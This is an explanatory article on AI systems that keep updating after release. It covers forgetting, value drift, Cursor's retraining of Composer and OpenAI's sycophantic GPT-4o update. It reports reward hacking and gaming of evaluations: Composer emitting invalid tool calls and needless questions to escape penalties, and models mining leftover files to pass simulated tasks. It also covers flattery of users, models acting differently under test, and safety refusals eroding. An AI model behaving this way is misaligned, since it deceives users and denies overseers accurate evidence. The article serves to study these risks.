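# AI systems that keep updating themselves: staying current without forgetting or drifting in values

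## What it means for an AI system to keep learning after release

Continual learning is learning from new experience over time without retraining from scratch, ideally while keeping what the system has already learned. The term applies to many kinds of machine learning system, but most current discussion concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how it behaves. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it writes by using those probabilities to draw one token after another. In most current products, the weights stop changing once the model is released.

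### The usual release cycle

A developer trains a model, freezes the weights, tests the frozen model and then releases it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that the freezing step is easy to miss, although a great deal depends on it. Because the weights are fixed, a government safety institute tests the same model that users get, and the test report stays valid until the next version. Companies update their models in separate rounds, in which they collect feedback, train a new version, test it and swap it in, so the model doesn't learn while people are using it.

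Other people's work also depends on the model staying frozen. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists what a released checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) accumulates: a benchmark report, a review by testers who try to make it misbehave, integration tests in other companies' software, and increasingly an outside sign-off. All of these apply to that exact set of weights. The paper treats the loss of this certification, rather than the computing expense, as the main drawback of changing the weights later.

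A frozen model's information goes out of date as the world changes. The Oxford post gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose training ended in January. CodeBot has no information about a software library released in March, can't learn a team's conventions, and repeats a mistake even after a hundred corrections. Laboratories have not yet fixed the problem. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post from October 2026, still describes deployed models as largely static, containing no information from after a fixed date.

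*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), the research behind that post, compares the condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but can't form new ones. A language model keeps what it learned in training and can use the most recent part of the current conversation, but nothing from the conversation becomes part of its long-term knowledge. According to the paper, retraining on a larger body of data works but costs too much to do often, while repeated fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller and more specific dataset, tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities.

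Staying current also takes more than storing new sentences. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* (2026) examines whether a system can drop the outdated belief, combine the new fact with older knowledge, and use the fact when a question only hints at it. A model is not current if it has memorised the name of a company's new chief executive but still names the old one when someone asks who signed this year's accounts.

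### Three levels of continual learning

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort systems by where new experience ends up. At the first level, it stays within one session. The system feeds the conversation so far back into the model as input, so a correction in the second message affects the answer to the fifth, but the effect disappears when the session closes. At the second level, the system writes to an external store that it can read in later sessions, such as a chatbot's memory feature, a coding agent's file of notes, or a searchable collection of documents. The weights are still fixed. At the third level, the system's own parameters, usually its weights, change in response to what happens after release, and the change carries over into every later session. Pacchiardi and colleagues also include systems that alter their own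 architecture at this level.

After turn *t* of session *s*, the system has an internal state *z*, and it draws its answer to an input *x* from the distribution p(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system *z* never changes, so the same input gives the same probabilities for every user on every day. In all three kinds of continual learner *z* changes, so two people who began with identical systems can end up with different ones. Updates at the second and third levels can be private to one user or shared by all. A mistake in a shared update reaches every user at once, while private updates produce thousands of variants that nobody has tested.

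In late 2026 the first two levels are ordinary features of commercial products and the third is still mostly research. Pacchiardi and colleagues described the same split in May, and newer sources agree. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from Apple and UC San Diego, notes that developers still apply the main weight-training methods chiefly before deployment, although a few recent systems update lasting weights during it. *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, from the newsletter Gradient Flow, counts more than twenty startups with some form of continual learning at the core of their business. Products already use stored memories and revised instructions, which are easy to make, inspect and reverse. Routine weight updates are harder to sell because customers will want to know about forgetting,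 privacy, poisoned data, auditing and how to undo a bad update.

Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition excludes one-off fine-tuning by a customer and new versions from the developer, since neither is continuous or automatic. On a strict reading, the third level would also exclude a system that a company retrains on its users' behaviour and releases every few days, because a person decides on each release. This boundary is awkward because the system's use still changes its weights, and the side effects can be the same as those of automatic updates. Pacchiardi and colleagues themselves use evidence from one-off fine-tuning to suggest what continuous learning might do.

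Learning at the lower levels can improve an agent substantially. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and an external memory learned from verdicts and corrections on its earlier work. With the model Mistral Large, it succeeded on first attempts 2.6 times as often as the same model with a fixed document collection. Mirtaheri and colleagues compared the two routes directly. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about nine billion weights, streams of related tasks in four settings: a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. They scored each task before the agent could learn from it, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks.

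| What the agent carried from task to task | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weight updates by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to success | 37.0% |
| Transcripts of earlier attempts, placed in its input | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

The transcripts also had an unintended effect. On the database tasks, agents with transcripts increasingly submitted an answer without first running a query to check it, and wrong submissions rose along with right ones. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking. Behaviour can therefore shift without any change to the weights. Weight updates can also cause unwanted changes. A second weight-training method, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen extra hints, cut success on the app tasks from 57.7% to 44.8%. These results are for one small model on 109 tasks, and Mirtaheri and colleagues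 cite another comparison, on a different kind of task, in which weight updates performed better.

### The stability-plasticity trade-off

Plasticity, the capacity to learn something new, conflicts with stability, the capacity to keep what was already learned. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) traces this conflict to a 1989 paper by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who found that small neural networks trained on one task and then on another lost the ability to do the first.

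Training on new material can damage old skills because each update is calculated only from the current batch of examples. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the wanted output for those examples more likely. A weight that helps the model recall a new software library may also help it do arithmetic, and if the batch contains no arithmetic, the update doesn't account for any damage to that skill. Replay addresses this directly by mixing old examples, such as arithmetic problems, into new training.

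A model can forget its safety training just as it can forget how to do arithmetic. When a developer teaches a model to refuse requests for malware, the training changes the same weights that hold the model's other abilities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses that no firewall separates "safety weights" from "capability weights".

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) measures the trade-off using Qwen3-8B and Wikipedia snapshots from four dates between November 2025 and February 2026. The experiment used two sets of facts from the snapshots, those that changed from one date to the next and those that stayed the same throughout. A good method should raise the model's score on the changed facts without affecting its score on the unchanged ones. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model's answers match the correct ones.

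One method rewrote the model's instructions but not its weights. Its score on changed facts reached 0.18 after the first round and 0.24 after the third, the best in the comparison, while its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Another method fine-tuned the weights while trying to keep the model close to its previous version to protect old knowledge, but its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to about 0.15. Reinforcement learning did better than either on balance because it gained on the changed facts without a matching loss on the unchanged ones.

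That last result is a reason not to treat the trade-off as fixed. How much stability a model loses in an update depends on the method and the kind of change. The anchored method that did badly on Wikipedia was the only one to finish a sequence of three unrelated tasks with no score below its starting point. Reinforcement learning lost accuracy when the task was to predict share prices from company filings, where the feedback is mostly noise. All of these results come from a single model with eight billion weights, so the ranking of methods could well change at larger sizes.

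Some forgetting may also be less severe than it looks. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) cites work by Kotha and colleagues, who restored lost performance with a small amount of data from the old task, which suggests that the model had lost access to the knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. This makes no difference to a user until someone restores the performance, but it makes the repair much easier for the developer.

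A network that has trained for a very long time can also become worse at learning anything new. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights on a series of languages, then tested how well they could still learn Vietnamese. This ability declined at every model size. The decline came later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size, and the decline appeared even when the mix of training languages never changed. Commercial models are far larger than any in that experiment, so any estimate of how soon they would have this problem is an extrapolation.

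### Lost abilities, lost safeguards and changed values

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). An update can damage either, and the two kinds of damage show up in different places.

A model can lose abilities when it is trained on new data. For example, fine-tuning a model on medical notes can make it worse at mathematics. Anyone who kept the mathematics test used before fine-tuning can detect the decline by running it again.

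When a system loses safety behaviour, its tendencies change, but its underlying abilities may be fully intact. The Oxford post describes a hypothetical case in which this happens to CodeBot through ordinary use, with no attacker involved. Users sometimes push back when CodeBot refuses to write malware, saying they are security professionals who need the code for a legitimate test. Many of them are telling the truth. If the training signal is user satisfaction, CodeBot learns that people who push back are usually honest and that giving way pleases them. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less often, though it had the knowledge to write the malware all along.

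A change of values is broader. "Values" here means stable tendencies, such as honesty or an unwillingness to help with harm, and doesn't imply inner experience. The worry is that training meant to change one tendency can change another, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call propensity cross-contamination. In one of their milder examples, rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often. In a more serious one, fine-tuning models on a narrow kind of bad behaviour made them misbehave in unrelated conversations.

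The changes on this list get progressively harder to detect. A developer worried that a model has lost mathematical ability knows to test it on mathematics, and one worried that it has stopped refusing harmful requests knows to send it some. For a change in values, it may not be obvious what to ask, because the change can show up on subjects far from anything in the training data. A value change is hidden if the tests in use don't reveal it. The Oxford post describes a worse version, in which a model learns to recognize the signs of a test, such as formal wording and systematic probing, and behaves more cautiously when they appear.

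The categories overlap. Suppose an updated model answers a dangerous chemistry question that its predecessor refused. It may have lost the ability to recognise the question as dangerous, or it may recognise the danger and answer anyway. The transcript looks the same in both cases, but the repair is different. Updates can also add abilities that nobody wanted. For example, CodeBot could become good at breaking into systems by learning from security researchers at work.

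When changes of any of these kinds build up over many updates without anyone choosing them, the result is drift.

### Measuring the distance between two versions

The standard measure of how far one version of a model has moved from another is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It compares two probability distributions over the same set of outcomes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

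The sum runs over every outcome x. The result is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm, it is measured in nats.

Take one harmful request and only two outcomes, refusing and complying. A reference model refuses with probability 0.9. After an update, the new model refuses with probability 0.6. Then

KL(updated‖reference) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ −0.24 + 0.55 ≈ 0.31 nats.

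Most of the total comes from the second term, because the updated model complies four times as often as the reference did. Swapping the two models changes the total to about 0.23, so a KL figure means little without the order of the models.

In a real language model, the outcomes are the tens of thousands of possible next tokens at each step, and an evaluator averages the divergence over many steps and prompts. This average can hide changes that affect only a few prompts. If one prompt in a thousand shows the shift above and the rest show none, the mean is about 0.0003 nats. KL divergence also doesn't show which way the behavior changed. If a model refuses half the time, a rise to 90% and a fall to 10% both give 0.37 nats, though the first makes the model more cautious and the second less. Some divergence is also the purpose of the update, since a model that has learned who won an election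 has to differ from its reference when someone asks about it.

Developers use KL divergence to measure how far a model has moved from a chosen reference. They also add it to the training objective as a penalty that grows as the model moves away from that reference. The anchored method in the Wikipedia experiment used this penalty, with the model's own previous version as the reference.

That choice of reference makes a large difference. Developers save checkpoints throughout training, and they can later test any of them or put one back into service. A frozen reference model is a checkpoint that developers never update and compare every later version against. Suppose six updates in a row each lower the refusal rate by five percentage points, taking it from 90% to 60% in total. Each update moves the model at most 0.013 nats from the version just before it, so a check that limits this distance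 to 0.05 nats would pass all six. By the end, however, the model has moved 0.31 nats from the original. The Oxford post proposes limiting the distance from the version that evaluators tested.

Developers need checkpoints for repair as well as for comparison. They can delete a harmful document from an external store, but no one has a reliable way to remove a single harmful pattern from the weights. The practical remedy at the third level is therefore to return to a checkpoint from before the problem began. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest automatic circuit-breakers that would pause learning or roll it back when a monitor raises an alarm. A rollback removes everything the model has learned since that checkpoint, including the new facts it was updated to learn.

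## Models retrained on their users' reactions: Composer and ChatGPT

Composer is the coding model inside Cursor, an AI code editor that was renamed Grok Build at the end of November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). A programmer types a request, and Composer reads files, edits code and runs commands to carry it out. In March 2026 Cursor described how it retrains Composer on these sessions, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. This is the borderline kind of continual learning described in the previous section, because the company still decides whether to release each version.

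### Learning from the Tab key

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a small, fast model that predicts a programmer's next edit. When the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a large record of which suggestions people accept.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

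0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method. The model's choices are partly random, and each update makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely and the ones that earned low rewards less likely. Over many updates, Tab should come to show a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and show nothing otherwise. The reward in the actual product is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

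The calculation is valid only for data that the current version of the model produced. Once an update changes the weights, the old records come from a different model, so Cursor has to release the new one to collect fresh records. Frequent release is therefore part of the method, and it also gets improvements to users sooner. For Tab, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

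### The five-hour loop

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the same approach applied to a much larger model. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals, uses them to adjust all the model's weights, and runs the new checkpoint through its test suites to look for significant regressions. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user.

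Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, gives a rougher description in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, saying that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a particular output. He would not discuss the reward signal behind Composer 2's main training, so outsiders can't check what it encourages.

Learning from live use is also inefficient. In a simulated coding task, a developer can have the model attempt the same problem 16 or 128 times and compare the results. With a real user, the model gets one attempt at each request, so the signal is noisy and each update needs a lot of data. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that runs the model during training, adds in the same interview that a failed simulation only wastes some computing time, while a failed live session gives a customer a bad experience. Cursor therefore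 trains Composer in simulation until it is good enough for people to use, and only then starts training it on live use.

*How we teach AI models* (Robinson, July 2026) tells general readers that their conversations don't update a model in real time. Strictly speaking, this is also true of Composer, which learns from batches of sessions between releases. But the delay is short enough that a complaint in the morning can affect the version someone uses that afternoon.

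Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one. With the new version, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and users' waiting time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it's hard to tell how reliable the two smaller changes are. All three also measure the product as users experience it, and an edit may stay in a codebase because it is right or because nobody has noticed its faults yet.

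### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises a model's reward without achieving what the reward was meant to encourage. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

One involved tool calls, the structured commands with which Composer reads a file or runs a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then started to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Training that penalizes honest attempts at hard tasks makes those attempts less likely, so responses that escape the penalty can become more likely without ever being rewarded. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid tool calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem.

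The other hack was harder to recognise. Composer increasingly responded to risky tasks with clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and a reply that only asks a question contains no edits to penalise. Cursor set Tab's reward for showing nothing at zero so that it would stay silent when unsure. If Composer similarly earns zero for a question and a negative reward for a bad edit, asking is the better choice whenever the edit looks likely to fail.

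Clarifying questions are often the right response, and Cursor wants Composer to ask them when a request is ambiguous, so a reviewer reading one conversation would probably see nothing wrong. The fault was visible only in the share of responses that contained edits, which would have fallen steeply if Cursor had done nothing. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the editing rate.

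### What Cursor's tests cover

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of the company's tests. The main test, CursorBench, uses tasks from Cursor engineers' own sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two well-known public benchmarks, and the instructions are shorter and vaguer. Cursor also records how many tokens the model uses, how long it takes and what it costs.

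A set of smaller evaluations covers the model's conduct as a colleague:

- whether it works out what an ambiguous request means
- whether it follows instructions and project rules
- whether it leaves the code alone when the user only asked a question
- whether its code and comments are of good quality
- how it handles interruptions and feedback in the middle of a task

Cursor also watches for unintended habits that emerge during training. It found the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes using none of its tools except the terminal. It adds rewards to correct such habits as they appear. After release, Cursor analyses live traffic to catch problems that the earlier tests miss, such as output that passes an automatic grader but feels worse to a developer.

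None of these evaluations tests honesty or the refusal of harmful requests. The ones on interruptions and unwanted edits come closest, since they measure whether the model stays responsive to the person in charge, but Cursor presents them as tests of product quality. A model that refuses less can even score higher on a benchmark. In Cursor's runs of the public benchmark Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's safety filters refused five tasks for GPT-5.4, and Cursor scored each as zero, which is a reasonable way to measure coding ability.

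Refusals could plausibly fade in Composer's training. Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so any safety training that Moonshot gave it came before Cursor's own training. Cassano describes the aim as devoting all of the model's capacity to software engineering inside Cursor and freeing the weights from "distractions". It's acceptable for the model to forget some ancient history as a result, but it might also become more willing to write malware, and the tests on this list wouldn't detect that.

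Jackson and colleagues describe the pre-release check as a guard against a version that is worse than the previous one. But at one release every five hours, there could be more than thirty in a week, enough for small declines to add up unnoticed, as in the earlier refusal example. The technical report mentions a KL penalty in Composer 2's training and discusses how to estimate the divergence accurately, but not which reference model to use.

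### The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI updates ChatGPT far less often than Cursor updates Composer, and each release goes through more kinds of review. Even so, in April 2025 it released a version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that tried too hard to please people, a behaviour called sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

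The update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI trains these updates with reinforcement learning, using a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. This time it added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

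Changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval makes up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. At 30% it still scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69, but at 40% the flattering answer does, by 0.72 to 0.68. Starting from 20%, two changes that each add ten percentage points would pass a test for flattery if tested separately, but a model that combined them would fail.

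OpenAI had four main kinds of check, and the update got through all of them.

| Check before release | What it examined | Outcome in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels in use | Some testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide | Did not block the release |
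| A/B test with a small group of users | Thumbs up and down, preferences between answers, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

The expert testers had not specifically reported sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Researchers at the company were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI also had evaluations for hallucination and deception, which it used mostly to track progress, not to block launches.

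The A/B test was also weak because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the training had just used as a reward. A model that has learned to win approval will look better on a test that measures approval, whatever else has changed. The same concern applies to Composer. Cursor doesn't publish its reward function, but user dissatisfaction is the sort of signal it trains on, so a fall in dissatisfied messages is weak evidence about anything the reward leaves out.

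OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback presumably removed the update's fresher data along with its flattery.

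OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. In a fuller account a few days later, it promised to add tests for sycophancy to its review process and to treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also planned to give hands-on testing more influence, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. The promise to block on judgement matters most, because it would have stopped the April update even without a sycophancy test. But it depends on testers noticing that something is wrong and persuading colleagues who have seen good test results.

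### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

In the next case, the training reward came from OpenAI rather than from users' reactions. ChatGPT developed a harmless habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, and its spread is unusually easy to follow because the words can be counted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit back to at least the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

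The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy was instructed to be playful and enthusiastic. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, roughly 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI suspected that the training was responsible for this, though the instructions alone might have explained it. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, it tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures. Nobody had intended to reward goblins, but they were common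 in the kind of writing that scored well.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. To find out whether the habit had spread, it tracked mentions of the creatures throughout training, with and without those instructions. The rate rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. This is good evidence that training in one setting changed behaviour in another, and OpenAI concluded that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training.

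Later training could then reinforce the habit. Developers often fine-tune a model on its own outputs. If the reward favours playful answers and some of those answers mention goblins, more of the fine-tuning examples will mention goblins, and the next round of training will make the model mention them even more often. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

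OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI used a written instruction. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that OpenAI twice instructed the model in the published prompt to avoid the subject unless it was clearly relevant. This suppressed the habit without removing it from the weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users switch the instruction off.

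"Goblin" was easy to trace because it is a rare word. OpenAI could count it in millions of conversations, search for it in the training data, and compare outputs with and without it. A growing tendency to agree with users or to hide mistakes could spread in the same way, but there would be no single word to search for.

### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, because it can exploit any part of the product that collects or processes feedback. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing else contradicts that score. Users of the real product are trying to finish their work, and they react when the model doesn't help them. Cursor can then treat each hack as a bug report and use it to improve the training.

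Cassano offers some support for this, saying that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behave differently, using tricks in the simulation to raise their reward. A model trained in the setting where people use it has less opportunity to do this.

Cursor's later experience weakens the contrast between simulated and live training. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which Cursor removed a feature from a codebase and had the model rebuild it. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out the form of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught both using AI agents as monitoring tools. Developers can therefore catch cheating in a simulation if they examine how the model reached its score. Live training also needed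 monitoring, since Cursor discovered the model's needless questions through a falling editing rate.

The argument also holds only if the reward captures what users want, a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves. In April 2025 people were slow to expose the problem because many liked the flattery at first. The small test group rated the update well, and the fault became obvious only after a full release and a weekend of use. Users can react only to what they notice and care about. A programmer may be pleased with code that contains a security hole, and someone who asks for malware won't complain when the model agrees to write it.

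Critics of this kind of training worry about a different failure, which *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes as developers losing control over generalisation, or how training in one situation changes behaviour in others.

In ordinary training before release, a developer chooses the tasks, can remove those that reward bad behaviour, and can add examples that reinforce the values it wants. An agent that learns mainly on the job trains on whatever work people give it, which nobody has selected with alignment in mind. Deployment then acts as another stage of training, but the objective is now to do well at the assigned job. By this argument, the agent should gradually come to resemble whatever kind of agent scores well at that job. How far this goes depends on how far the updates can move it from the version the developer tested.

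The essay compares this to how incentives at work change people. Employees rewarded for billable hours can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulation. An agent with similar incentives might change in similar ways. Developers also don't understand well which training leads to which wider changes, and narrow training sometimes causes broad misbehaviour, an effect called emergent misalignment. The workplace comparison is only an analogy, and the essay doesn't show that any deployed product's values have changed in this way.

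The OpenAI cases support only part of the argument. Users' approval did make GPT-4o more flattering, much as the comparison with sales would suggest. But the goblins came from a reward that OpenAI designed and applied in its own training, so developers' control over generalisation was already incomplete before any learning from deployment. Cursor also keeps some control, because it chooses which reactions count, writes the reward function and can reject a checkpoint. The two hacks it has published involve tool calls and editing, and neither shows a change in honesty or in willingness to help with harm. But without tests for those tendencies, the lack of any reported change is not strong evidence that they stayed the same.

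Cursor and its critics could both be right. Live use may well reveal that a model is failing its users, but training on their reactions could also slowly teach it to please them in ways that the developer or other people would object to.

The essay suggests giving the model a small amount of character training, which reinforces the values the developer wants, before each redeployment. It mentions a daily schedule and cites Jackson and colleagues (2026), apparently the Composer post, as a template for the procedure, but Jackson and colleagues don't describe any character training. The step would fit into a five-hour loop without much difficulty, since Cursor already stops to test every checkpoint. Cursor could also ask the model a fixed set of questions about honesty and refusals at that point.

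This is manageable while everyone shares one model. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations and types of work, each of which would learn from its own users. Pacchiardi and colleagues think testing after every update would be ideal, but infeasible once updates are frequent and specific to each user. If a hundred organisations each had their own version, updated every five hours, there would be up to 480 new checkpoints a day.

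## Teaching a model new facts, and what else changes

The updates to Composer and ChatGPT were partly meant to change how the models behave. A developer may instead want only to teach a model a new fact, such as who won last month's election, without changing how it behaves. But training on the fact changes the same weights as any other training, and researchers have measured effects on unrelated answers.

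### How new facts reach a model

Continued pretraining is the method closest to a model's original training. The developer collects newer text, mostly web pages, and continues training the model to predict each next token. The developer doesn't list the facts to learn, but if enough pages name a new prime minister, the model becomes more likely to write that name after the relevant words. Developers usually do this before the training that turns a model into a chatbot, so they generally have to repeat that chatbot training after each update.

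A developer can teach a model particular facts with synthetic document fine-tuning. As *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* explains, someone writes a description of a world in which a claim is true, and a language model turns it into thousands of documents that take the claim for granted, such as news articles, recipes or research papers. The developer then fine-tunes the target model on these documents. Researchers mostly use this method to plant false beliefs and study the results, but it works the same way for true ones.

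Direct editing skips the documents. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, cite work by Meng and colleagues, who found that a model's memory of a fact can be concentrated in surprisingly few places. An editor can therefore calculate a change to those weights. In a simplified version, one layer of the network multiplies an input vector *k*, standing for "the chief executive of Acme", by a matrix of weights *W*. The result is a vector *v*, which leads to the old name. To get a vector *v′* that leads to the new name, the smallest possible change is

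*W′* = *W* + (*v′* − *v*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying *W′* by *k* now gives *v′*, but the output for any other input *q* also changes by (*v′* − *v*)(*k*ᵀ*q*)/(*k*ᵀ*k*), which is zero only if *q* has no overlap with *k*. The vectors for Acme's finance director and for a rival's chief executive probably overlap with *k*. Practical editing methods use formulas designed to limit changes to other outputs, but they still alter weights that many facts share. They also mostly handle facts of the form "subject, relation, object", so they suit a change of chief executive better than the manual for a new software library.

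Retrieval does not change the model's weights. When a question arrives, software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. Replacing a document updates the system.

### Eleven years of web pages, one month at a time

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested continued pretraining over an unusually long period. Their benchmark uses 114 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a public archive, dating from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with three billion weights on the first snapshot, then updated it on each of the others in order. In the larger runs, each of the 113 updates used about 2.9 billion tokens.

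They compared continually updating one model with retraining from scratch about every two years. The seven retrained models used 1.16 trillion tokens in total and the updated model used 440 billion, so retraining needed 2.6 times as much computation.

The scores are based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Each figure below is the logarithm of a method's perplexity minus the logarithm of the perplexity of a model trained from scratch on the whole period. Lower is better, and a gap of 0.08 means the method's perplexity is about 8% higher.

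| Training material for each update | Current month | Earlier months |
|---|---|---|
| New pages only | −0.011 | 0.082 |
| New pages only, with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous month's model | −0.011 | 0.082 |
| Half new pages, half old | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| An equal share from every month so far | 0.044 | 0.001 |
| Half new, half old, with smaller weight changes as the years pass | 0.016 | −0.002 |
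| No updates: retraining from scratch about every two years | 0.037 | −0.003 |

Training on new pages alone gave the best predictions for the current month and the worst for earlier ones. Replay prevented nearly all of the decline on earlier months. The KL penalty had no visible effect, perhaps because its reference changed with every update. Replay requires the developer to keep old data, which may be a problem if some of it has to be deleted. But *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found, in tests on smaller tasks, that text generated by the model itself can replace the stored examples.

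How much old material to replay depends on the subject. For the documentation of NumPy, a programming library from 1995, using half old pages cut the gap on current versions from 0.070 to 0.038. For PyTorch, released in 2016, the same mix raised the gap from −0.002 to 0.032, and giving every month an equal share raised it to 0.119. Many of the old pages predate PyTorch. A model that has to stay current on a fast-moving subject can benefit from forgetting some of what it learned, but this forgetting shows up as damage in a single score for old material.

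Li and colleagues found no method that matched retraining on every test. They scored most of the tests by perplexity because accuracy scores were too noisy for models of this size. Perplexity counts every token, so it also reflects changes in page layout and style. The models trained without replay did much better on a test restricted to names in Wikipedia articles, so they may have lost less factual knowledge than the table suggests.

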